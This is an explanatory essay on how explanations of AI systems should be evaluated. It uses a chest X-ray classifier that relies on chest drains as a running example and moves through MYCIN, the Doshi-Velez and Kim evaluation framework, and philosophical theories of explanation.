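# Should explanations of AI systems be judged by the needs of specific users and tasks?

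## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what it could be judged by

An explanation of an AI system is information given to a person about why the system produced an output, or about how it generally behaves. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. Most of it concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Anyone with access can print the weights, but nobody can tell why the network produced an output just by reading them. An explanation therefore has to leave a great deal out, and researchers disagree about how to tell whether it has left out the right things. Some ask whether it helped the person who read it, while others first want to know whether it is true of the system.

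### A classifier that flags collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Radiologists usually find it on a chest X-ray, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Several groups have trained neural networks to flag the condition. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a reproduction of one published network on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect). It reached 0.87, in line with the published result.

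A radiologist then reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapses it had missed were in patients without a drain. When the team split the test cases accordingly, the AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC obscured this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The drain is the treatment, so the classifier did better on patients doctors had already treated than on untreated patients, for whom the condition is life-threatening.

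Researchers call such a misleading cue a shortcut. Newer systems show signs of the same one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. It found a much smaller gap, with scores of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, though some of the X-rays labelled drain-free turned out to contain drains. A gap in scores only suggests that a model relies on the drain, because patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as having larger collapses that are easier to see. Finding out whether the network depends on the drain requires looking at how it reaches its outputs.

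### What the common kinds of explanation would show

Suppose a hospital installs a classifier like this, and it flags an X-ray. A *saliency map* is a picture marking the parts of the input that most affected the output. Here it might highlight the edge of the lung or the drain. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf et al., 2023) used two methods to produce maps for a network of this type. On some X-rays, both methods highlighted the drain instead of the collapse.

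A *feature attribution* scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. A saliency map is a feature attribution whose features are pixels or patches of the image. With named features, the result would be a short table, with scores such as +0.45 for a visible drain, +0.15 for a gap between lung and chest wall, and −0.05 for the patient's position (these numbers are invented). Someone has to choose the named features beforehand, and if that person doesn't think of drains, the table will leave them out.

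Another option is to show similar past cases. Sze-To and Tizhoosh (2020), in *Searching for Pneumothorax in Half a Million Chest X-Ray Images*, turned each of 551,383 X-rays into a list of 1,024 numbers. For a new X-ray, their system retrieves the 11 or 51 nearest ones and takes a majority vote of their labels. An attentive doctor who looks at the retrieved images may become suspicious if nearly all of them contain drains. The retrieved cases are the basis of this system's output. If the hospital instead attached an image search to a separate classifier, the retrieved cases might have little to do with how that classifier arrived at its score.

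A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output. The usual method alters the X-ray until the classifier's answer flips, and the viewer has to work out what changed. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) instead used an image generator to add or remove the drain, changing the rest of the image as little as possible, and measured how the classifier's score changed. To check the method, they trained three classifiers on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung also showed a drain. Adding or removing the drain changed the scores by an average of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03 respectively, so the change was larger when they had built more bias into the training data.

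Last, a *rule list* is a series of if-then statements. An invented example for this case is "if a drain is visible, flag the X-ray; otherwise, if the lung's edge has come away from the chest wall, flag it; otherwise, do not flag it." Some classifiers consist of such rules, so the list describes them exactly. A rule list can only approximate a neural network, so somebody has to check how often the two agree.

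### Four readers with four questions

The radiologist is an *end user*, a person who relies on the system's output in their work but did not build the system. They want to know whether the flag is right for one patient. A saliency map that highlights only the drain is useful to them because it gives them a reason to set the flag aside and look again.

The patient wants to know why a doctor proposes to put a tube in their chest, and how sure anyone is. A plain sentence may help them more than an X-ray with highlighted areas, which probably helps little.

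A hospital safety officer has to decide whether the classifier should stay in use and for which patients. Instead of an explanation of this particular X-ray, the officer needs evidence about many cases together, such as the AUC with and without drains or the average effect of redrawing them.

The developer wants to know what the network has learned and how to get rid of it. To help with this, Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 small classifiers at successive depths of the network and measured how confident each was. The confidence curves for patients with and without drains, and with and without a collapse, ran close together until the thirteenth block of layers and then separated. This suggests where the developer could intervene in the network, but it would mean nothing to the patient.

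*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) sorts audiences by expertise into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. Purpose matters too. In the X-ray case, a radiologist and a patient may know equally little about neural networks and still need different things from an explanation because they would use it for different purposes.

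### What one could measure, and how the measures come apart

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. If the classifier's score depends on the drain, a faithful map highlights the drain. A map that highlighted the edge of the lung would look more sensible to a radiologist but would be wrong about the classifier.

A *mental model* is a person's picture of how a system works and when it will succeed or fail. A radiologist with a good mental model of this classifier would not be reassured by a negative result for a patient without a drain.

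One way to test a person's mental model is *forward simulation*, in which they predict the AI model's output from an input and an explanation. A researcher might show a radiologist an image of a lung that has fully re-expanded with the drain still in place. A radiologist who understands that the model uses the drain as a shortcut will predict that it flags the image, even though they can see that the lung is fine.

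*Appropriate reliance* means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, and the corresponding attitude is called *calibrated trust*. The radiologist would accept the flag on a real collapse and overrule the flag on the healthy lung with a drain. A test of reliance needs both correct and incorrect outputs, because an explanation that only makes people more confident in the system will help them when the output is right and harm their decisions when it is wrong.

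The X-ray studies suggest that a explanation can do well on one of these criteria and poorly on another. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight saliency methods on collapsed lungs. The first test measured how well each map matched a reference outline of the collapse, with 1 being a perfect match. A method called XRAI scored highest, at 0.224. (A single average outline, used for every patient, scored 0.142, and a network trained specifically to draw outlines scored 0.404.) The second test replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which should drastically change any map that reflects what the classifier has learned. XRAI failed this test because its maps stayed more alike than the maps of two unrelated X-rays typically are. Grad-CAM, another widely used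 method, passed the randomisation test but located the collapse no better than the average outline.

So the method that located the disease best failed a basic check of whether its maps reflected the model. The check is minimal, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them. Matching the outline of the disease is also different from being faithful to the model, because a map that correctly showed the model relying on the drain would match poorly.

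An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a system better while hardly changing their decisions. Wollek and colleagues gave three radiologists 160 X-rays with the model's prediction, and then added a saliency map. Sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the radiologists caught, went from 64% to 65%. Specificity, the share of X-rays without a collapse that they correctly cleared, stayed at 84%. The radiologists reported afterwards that the maps had helped them judge the model's strengths and weaknesses, including its attention to chest tubes. This is thin evidence that their mental models improved, because the study had only three readers and didn't test whether they could predict the model's outputs.

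*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a similar split. Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of them false, once with older saliency methods and once with a counterfactual video in which the features behind the prediction fade away. On a five-point scale, the counterfactuals raised confidence in the correct predictions by 0.15. Confidence in the false predictions should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04, a difference well within chance. One radiologist came to suspect that the model was using the chest tube to predict a collapsed lung. That suspicion is valuable to a safety officer or a developer, even though the videos did not help the radiologists catch false predictions.

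In an extreme case, an explanation could consist of the complete list of the network's weights and the instructions for running it. This would describe perfectly what the model computes, but no radiologist could use it to predict a single output.

### How the question arose

The problem is older than neural networks of this kind. In the 1970s and 1980s, much AI research went into expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics, and it could print its own reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply: the organism is already known to be gram-negative,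 rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again prints the larger goal that this rule serves, and typing HOW prints the grounds for any earlier conclusion. Faithfulness was hardly an issue, since the printed text was a translation of the rule the program was running.

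People still found the explanations inadequate. One MYCIN rule held that a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bone and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not justify it. When Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, the explanation facility was of surprisingly little use to them. Some of MYCIN's behaviour also had no medical reason. The program tried its rules in numerical order, so it often considered one possibility before another only because somebody had entered that rule first.

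In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe added the complaint that MYCIN's answers took no account of who was asking or why, although they accurately described part of its reasoning. Their prototype let users rate their expertise from 1 to 10 and adjusted the detail to match. When a novice asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, it explained in two steps that the gland raises blood calcium, which causes the stones. It supplied the intermediate biology on request.

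*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a history written for the explainable AI program of the US defence research agency DARPA, describes how researchers came to call the belief that replaying a program's steps amounts to explaining them the "recap as explanation myth". It also reports a ranking of 15 abilities that a medical system might have, in which explaining its decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. The medical system MYCIN failed at least partly for practical reasons unrelated to its explanations. A consultation took 20 minutes, staff had to enter all the patient data by hand, and the wards had no computer terminals.

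Interest in expert systems faded, and for about two decades from the early 1990s researchers produced little new work on explanation, a period Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter". It ended when deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came into wide use in the 2010s. These networks had no rules to print, and their developers often did not understand how they worked. Developers struggled to recover even the sort of readable steps that MYCIN's users had found inadequate.

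Researchers give roughly three answers to what makes an explanation good, with positions in between. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 that the way an explanation is tested should depend on what is claimed for it. Anyone who claims that an explanation helps radiologists should test it with radiologists at work, while a more modest claim can rest on lay people doing a simplified task or on a formal measure that involves no people. A second group holds that a good explanation is simply one that is useful to a person with a purpose. A third group puts accuracy about the model first, and holds that an explanation that is wrong about what the model computes has failed, even if people find it helpful.

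## Doshi-Velez and Kim: the test should match the claim

In early 2017, Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years on interpretability in machine learning, but researchers had not agreed on how to tell whether a method worked. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two usual approaches to evaluation. Some researchers tested a system in an application, or a simplified version of one, and concluded that if it was useful, it must be interpretable. Others declared that a type of model, such as rule lists or linear models with few features, was interpretable, and then tried to get the best performance from it. Both groups relied largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

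Doshi-Velez and Kim gave intuition some credit, because people are the right judges of whether something is understandable, and these models did look understandable to people. But intuition isn't enough to compare models. If one model bases its output on three features and another on three typical past cases, calling both "sparse" doesn't help a hospital choose between them. Intuition also can't show whether all rule lists are equally easy to follow, or whether a doctor and a lawyer need the same kind of explanation.

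### When a system needs explaining

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some systems don't need explanations, such as software that selects advertisements, sorts mail by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding. Either a mistake does little harm, or engineers have studied the problem and tested the system so well that people trust it even though it is imperfect.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that the developers could not write down everything they wanted from the system, so they can neither train it for the missing part nor test for it. An engineer can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and plan accordingly, but incompleteness leaves an error of unknown size. For example, a classifier that gives an X-ray a 70% chance of showing a collapsed lung is uncertain. If its developers never thought to require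 that it work on patients without a chest drain, the problem was also incomplete, and they could not have discovered this from the 70% figure.

The paper describes five such situations. A scientist wants knowledge, but nobody can specify in advance what would count as knowledge, so the scientist can only ask for explanations and try to learn from them. Safety can't be fully specified because nobody can list every circumstance in which a complex system may fail. Ethical aims such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and a developer who explicitly protects certain groups can still miss a bias that nobody considered. Sometimes the system's objective only approximates the real goal, as when a clinical system aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may also compete, and people may not know how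 much of one they must give up for the other. This last case fits the definition least well, since developers could often measure the trade-off directly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanation is only one way to make such gaps visible. The chest drain problem supports this, because a radiologist found it without any explanation of how the network worked.

### Three levels of evaluation

Machine learning researchers already expect a test to fit the claim. They test a game-playing program against a human player and a general algorithm on many standard datasets. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for the same in research on explanations and distinguish three levels of evaluation.

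*Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation with the intended users on the real task or part of it. Researchers would judge a homework-hint system by how well students do on a later test, and a tool for correcting outlines in microscope images by how well people correct the outlines. Researchers may shorten the task so that more experts will take part. The earlier study of three radiologists using saliency maps was a small test of this kind.

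The paper adds an easily overlooked baseline, which is how much explanations written by *people* help others do the same task. A comparison with no explanation can show only that a method is better than nothing. A radiologist might get more from a colleague's note that the model seems to react to drains than from any saliency map, and researchers would need the human baseline to find this out. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, repeat this requirement but report that researchers in their field rarely do application-grounded evaluation.

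*Human-grounded evaluation* also uses people, often lay people, but gives them a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. It costs less and suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or do forward simulation. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the model's output and work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. In another variant, researchers corrupt part of the model's output and ask people to find the false part.

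*Functionally-grounded evaluation* scores an explanation by a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once someone has validated the measure, or the type of model, with people. If one team has shown that doctors can follow short decision trees, another can make short trees more accurate and report the improvement without recruiting doctors. They also accept formal measures when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

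So a researcher who has only counted rules can claim that the list is shorter, but not that it helps anyone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of one popular kind of explanation, finds that most evaluations have been functionally grounded, which is the easiest level. Application-grounded evaluations remain rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions.

### A table of tasks and methods

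The cheaper levels of evaluation are useful only if their results help predict how well explanations work in real use, and how well they do so has to be tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed investigating this with a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column a method of explanation, and each cell would record how well the method served people doing the task. In their example, one cell would record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia in US patients under 30.

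Here is a toy version with made-up numbers. Each cell shows how many points an explanation adds to people's score on the task, out of 100.

| Task | Feature attribution | Similar past cases | Long rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checks one flagged X-ray | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Moderator judges one reported post | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Astronomer seeks patterns across galaxies | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Auditor seeks bias across loan decisions | 3 | 5 | 9 |

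The doctor's row resembles the moderator's, and the astronomer's resembles the auditor's, although medicine has little to do with social media. *Matrix factorisation* is a way of finding such patterns in a table too large to inspect by eye. It looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that reproduce all the cells. Two are enough here. Give each task two numbers, *a* and *b*, for how much it needs each factor, and each method two numbers, *p* and *q*, for how much of each factor it supplies. Every cell is then

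*gain = a × p + b × q*.

The needs (*a*, *b*) are (4, 1) for the doctor, (3, 1) for the moderator, (1, 4) for the astronomer and (1, 3) for the auditor. Feature attribution supplies (3, 0), similar cases (2, 1) and the long rule list (0, 3). The doctor's gain from similar cases is therefore 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9, as in the table.

Now suppose a bank wants explanations for loan officers who review one application at a time. It tests two methods and finds that feature attribution adds 6 points and the rule list adds 3. From 3*a* = 6 and 3*b* = 3 it follows that *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so showing similar cases, a method the bank never tried, should add 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 points. Online shops use the same technique to guess what a customer will like from a few earlier ratings. The technique reduces the count of numbers needed more as the table grows. A table of 100 tasks and 50 methods has 5,000 cells,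 but two factors require only 300 numbers, two for each task and each method.

The calculation does not show what the factors mean. In the toy table, *a* looks like a need for quick reasons about one case and *b* like a need for general patterns. This is a guess, and other pairs of factors would reproduce the cells equally well. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to propose a meaning, test it and revise it. They acknowledged that the table would be expensive to fill because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. They called for shared collections of problems, such as clinical cases or loan decisions, linked to experts who had agreed to test methods on them.

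### What tasks and methods might have in common

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not wait for the table before guessing at the factors. On the side of the task, they list four:

- whether the user needs to understand the model's behaviour in general (*global*) or one particular output (*local*);
- which part of the problem is incomplete, and how severely. Someone may be merely curious about how self-driving cars decide, or want to check that they drive safely in cities, or want to check specific sensor readings that could send the car 10 cm off the road;
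- how much time the user has, which may be moments at a bedside and hours or days in a laboratory;
- what the user knows. Domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may have a narrower concern.

The method-related factors concern *cognitive chunks*, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for the basic units of an explanation. A chunk may be a single pixel, a meaningful group of pixels such as "chair", or a typical past case. Explanations differ in the form and number of their chunks and in their structure, for example whether they define a new concept before using it in later rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list how chunks combine and how well people understand statements of uncertainty. Their list, which they call incomplete, does not include faithfulness.

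Although Doshi-Velez and Kim focus on tasks, they leave room for an explanation to be good in general, not only for a particular person. They want human-grounded tests, ideally, to "depend only on the quality of the explanation", whether the explanation is the model itself or was produced afterwards, and whether or not the model's prediction was correct. Their main example is forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output. This is still a task, so "quality" here amounts to usefulness for the very general purpose of predicting the model. The test also partly checks faithfulness, because people who believe a misleading explanation will tend to predict the wrong outputs. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer does not check this.

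Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect the same needs to recur across tasks, and their whole proposal depends on whether this turns out to be true. If every task had its own needs, no small set of factors could summarize the table, and a result from one hospital would be of no use to the next.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Doshi-Velez and Kim tested a small part of this bet with Lage, Chen and other colleagues in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They studied *decision sets*, collections of independent if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand but told participants that a machine learning system had worked out what to recommend to aliens. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't draw on outside knowledge. The system recommended food in one version and medicine in the other. The logic was identical, but a mistake about medicine was supposed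 to feel more serious.

They varied three kinds of complexity. The decision sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 items in each recommendation. They contained 1, 3 or 5 cognitive chunks, here meaning combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules, either under a name or written out each time. The conditions that applied to the alien appeared between 2 and 5 times. Participants had to predict the recommendation, check whether a suggested one followed the rules, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

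The team recruited 900 people online, 150 for each combination of subject and type of complexity. It excluded more than half, nearly all for failing practice questions, which left 367. Additional chunks slowed people most, by around 20 seconds over the range tested. Greater length added around 10 seconds, and its effect was statistically significant in only one of the two subjects. Repetition added a few seconds at most, with no significant effect in either. An earlier round of the experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found a small slowdown from repetition, about two seconds per repeat. These results suggest that some designers of decision sets had worked to reduce the kind of complexity that matters least, the overlap between rules.

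In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the longer report on the experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that people worked 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring combination had its own name. The team had expected them to work faster. Perhaps people lost time looking up the definition in one line and applying it in another. Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 method factors include this kind of structure.

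None of the three kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time.

The pattern held across both subjects and all three tasks, though questions about a changed fact took longest and produced the most errors. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one subject, 19 went in the same direction in both, and the other two were unclear in one. Lage and colleagues took this consistency as a sign that general design principles may exist and that researchers can use simpler tasks at lower cost.

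This supports the bet only within narrow limits. The two subjects differed in their wording and apparent stakes but not in their logic, and all three tasks required people to work through the rules by hand, which is quite different from what a radiologist does when deciding whether to overrule a classifier. The participants who remained were also those who could already handle such rules. An earlier study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), involved people in the search for models that were both accurate and interpretable, and its results pointed the other way. People tended to favour different formal measures on different datasets. These were only trends, but they suggest that a measure validated on one task may not carry over to another.

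### Whether anyone has built the table

Nobody appears to have built the table, though several groups have built something related. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, drew a diagram with eight groups of explanation methods on one side and the purposes people have for them, such as debugging a model, on the other. They put a cloud between the two sides because so few connections were well established. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, suggested avoiding the need for the table by asking users what kind of explanation they need and designing a method to meet that specification, instead of discovering the factors from thousands of results.

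In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Doshi-Velez, did fill in a table, but with opinions. They asked 35 experts and 32 potential users of an investment tool to rate the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation for different purposes, on a five-point scale. The experts rated completeness 4.37 for auditing a model but only 3.11 for supporting a decision. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications, which included hiring and medical diagnosis. This would be expected if needs recur across fields, but with only about seven experts per application, the study could easily have missed real differences. Both groups rated faithfulness, which was not on the 2017 list, highest overall. For assessing what an AI system can do, however, the potential users rated ease of understanding highest.

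The closest attempt to measure performance is *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), again including Doshi-Velez. They consider it impractical to test every combination of explanation and task. Existing results are also hard to combine. For counterfactual simulation, one study found a feature attribution method called LIME best, while another found typical examples better, and neither result shows why. Nofshin and colleagues therefore replaced the methods in the columns with *properties* of explanations, such as faithfulness and robustness (roughly, similar inputs getting similar explanations). They first ran the tasks on simulated users, programs that imitate how a person learns from explanations, and then tested the resulting predictions on real people.

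Faithfulness mattered for forward simulation and for checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. Robustness mattered for counterfactual simulation. How much people benefited from a short explanation depended on how much mental effort they could put in. The simulations had predicted all of these results, though they matched the best-performing participants most closely. These three tasks fill only a small part of the table, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that nobody can do without an explanation. People can often make real decisions without one, as when a radiologist reads an X-ray unaided.

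A recent study of fraud detection comes closer to a single row of the original table. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of Shapley values, a feature attribution method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, produced 3,735 recorded interactions in a realistic fraud-detection setting, but the study covers only one task and one family of methods.

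Researchers keep proposing new explanation methods. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. Such studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the survey left out. The team also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem is that researchers develop a method first and only afterwards ask what it is for and how anyone would know that it works. They don't think researchers were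 unaware of earlier appeals, including the one from 2017.

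## The view that an explanation is always for someone and for some purpose

Many twentieth-century philosophers of science treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. On that view, Newton's theory either explains the tides or it doesn't, no matter who asks. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argued that this view leaves out a third element, the context in which someone asks for the explanation. Researchers who judge explanations of AI systems by their users hold a version of this idea, and some of the objections to van Fraassen apply to their version too.

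### Why this rather than that?

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express several questions. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why it was Adam and not Eve, why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't give the apple back, but not why he chose it over other fruit. The alternatives the asker has in mind are the *contrast class*.

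The asker also has a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on usually wants to hear something like "we are expecting company". If they are rewiring the house, he may want to hear that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb. Both answers can be true, but each would be useless in the other situation.

A why-question therefore has three parts: the fact to be explained (*P*), the contrast class (*X*), and the relevance relation (*R*). An answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*", where *A* stands in the relation *R* to *P* and *X*.

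Changing the contrast class can leave a why-question without an answer. Paresis develops in only some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he has paresis and the other members don't, there is no answer. The same can happen with the X-ray classifier. A chest drain may explain why it flagged one patient and not another who has no drain. If every patient on a ward has a drain and the classifier flagged only one, the drain doesn't explain why it flagged that patient and not the others, even if the drain raised that patient's score.

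Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours *P* over the alternatives, and an answer can do this without making *P* likely. In one example there are 1,000 possibilities. Ten of them, including *P*, the one that occurred, start with a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remainder. The answer lowers the probability of *P* to 0.090 but puts each rival at about 0.001, which makes *P* about a hundred times as probable as any rival.

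One answer can also make another irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Then the fact that Janet applied in history explains her rejection better than the fact that she is a woman.

Van Fraassen argues that explanations would depend on context even if people knew everything. An omniscient being would have the information to answer any question, but not the complete explanation. Information is not in itself an explanation, just as nobody is a neighbour except in relation to someone else. Likewise, a complete list of a neural network's weights is not in itself an explanation.

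### Explaining as something people do

Van Fraassen analyses the logic of questions and answers, but the philosopher Peter Achinstein starts from the person explaining. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Achinstein holds that to explain something is to say something with the intention of making the matter understandable. The speaker intends to do this by letting the listener know that what is said correctly answers a question, which need not be a why-question.

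The listener sets "instructions" for the answer, often without stating them. Someone who asks why the power has gone out at home usually wants to get it back on, so a true account of the physics of electric currents would be the wrong answer. Achinstein also excludes correct answers that convey nothing to the listener. He does not count "186,000 miles per second" as an explanation of the speed of light, because the number is too large to mean much by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it might help to add that light could go around the Earth seven and a half times in a second. It also says that Achinstein never makes clear enough which answers have the right sort of content.

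In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein argues that van Fraassen's theory is not genuinely pragmatic, meaning dependent on the people involved, but that his own is. The criticism has some merit, because once the contrast class and the standard of relevance are specified, one can use van Fraassen's theory to assess an answer largely without considering who will hear it. But two customers may ask a bank the same question about a credit score and need different replies, because only one of them knows what a default rate is.

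### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on what counts as relevant. In logic, a relation is only a set of pairs, so for any true statement *A* and any fact *P*, one can define a relation that links them. Under the theory, *A* then explains *P* relative to that relation.

In their example, a person asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and counts only the influence of the stars as relevant. An astrologer accurately describes the positions of the heavenly bodies and uses astrological theory to derive the date. The description is true and favours the right date over the others, so it seems to be an excellent explanation by van Fraassen's formal criteria.

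Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked a limit that van Fraassen had stated: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors can be part of an explanation, and the asker's interests determine which of those are relevant. A scientist should therefore reject the question about the stars. In Lloyd and Anderson's example, Bill asks why one person in a group developed lung cancer, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Dick's tarot reader has told him that smoking is irrelevant, but he can't dismiss the question on that basis. He would need a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, and without one he can only admit that he doesn't know the answer.

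Kitcher and Salmon argue that if van Fraassen accepts any such limit, he must also accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond agreeing with what people observe, which his philosophy of science denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that current science is the only guide anyone has to what is objectively relevant. People who believe in a deeper standard will therefore accept and reject the same explanations in practice as people who don't.

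The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* argues that this defence is plausible as far as it goes but leaves a problem. Scientists sometimes disagree about whether a model explains something without disputing whether it is true, and consulting accepted science doesn't settle that disagreement.

For neural networks, the defence is weaker still. Medicine has well-supported theories about smoking and lung cancer, but often nobody has a comparable theory of what a particular network's output depends on, which is why people use explanation methods. A radiologist can't look up whether an explanation of the classifier is as baseless as an astrological one. Somebody has to test it, for example by removing the drain from the image and seeing whether the score changes.

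The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes two ways explanation might depend on people's interests. Interests obviously affect which fact someone wants explained, and traditional theories can accept this. A much more controversial claim is that interests also affect whether an answer explains that fact, even once the question is completely specified.

Van Fraassen tried to support the stronger claim with a story about a tower. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. In the story, a man chose the tower's height so that its shadow would cover a certain terrace at sunset, and the shadow therefore seems to explain the height. Critics, including Kitcher and Salmon, reply that the man's desire for such a shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height. This reply seems right. But people who want to judge explanations of AI systems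 by users' needs mostly need only the weaker claim, that the user determines the question and the facts about the system determine which answers are correct.

### Who asks about an AI system

Tim Miller brought much of this work to the attention of AI researchers with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. They expect one or two causes instead of a complete list, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also treat explaining as a kind of conversation, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already knows. In one of his examples, someone asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle. A good answer is that the animal has eight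 legs and beetles have six. The number of eyes might also have affected the label, but the person doesn't need a list of everything the program used.

A system's *stakeholders*, the people with an interest in it, can have many different questions about it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), by Tomsett and colleagues, distinguishes six stakeholder roles. The table below applies them to a credit-scoring system, using invented questions.

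| Role | In lending | A likely question |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Developer of the scoring model | Which part of the model causes these errors? |
| Operator | Clerk who enters the application | What does the system do with what I type in? |
| Executor | Loan officer who decides | Should I follow this low score? |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me? |
| Data-subject | Past customer whose records trained the model | How did the developers use my records? |
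| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Does the model treat some groups unfairly? |

One person can have several of these roles. A loan officer at a small bank may also type in the application, and an applicant may be a past customer.

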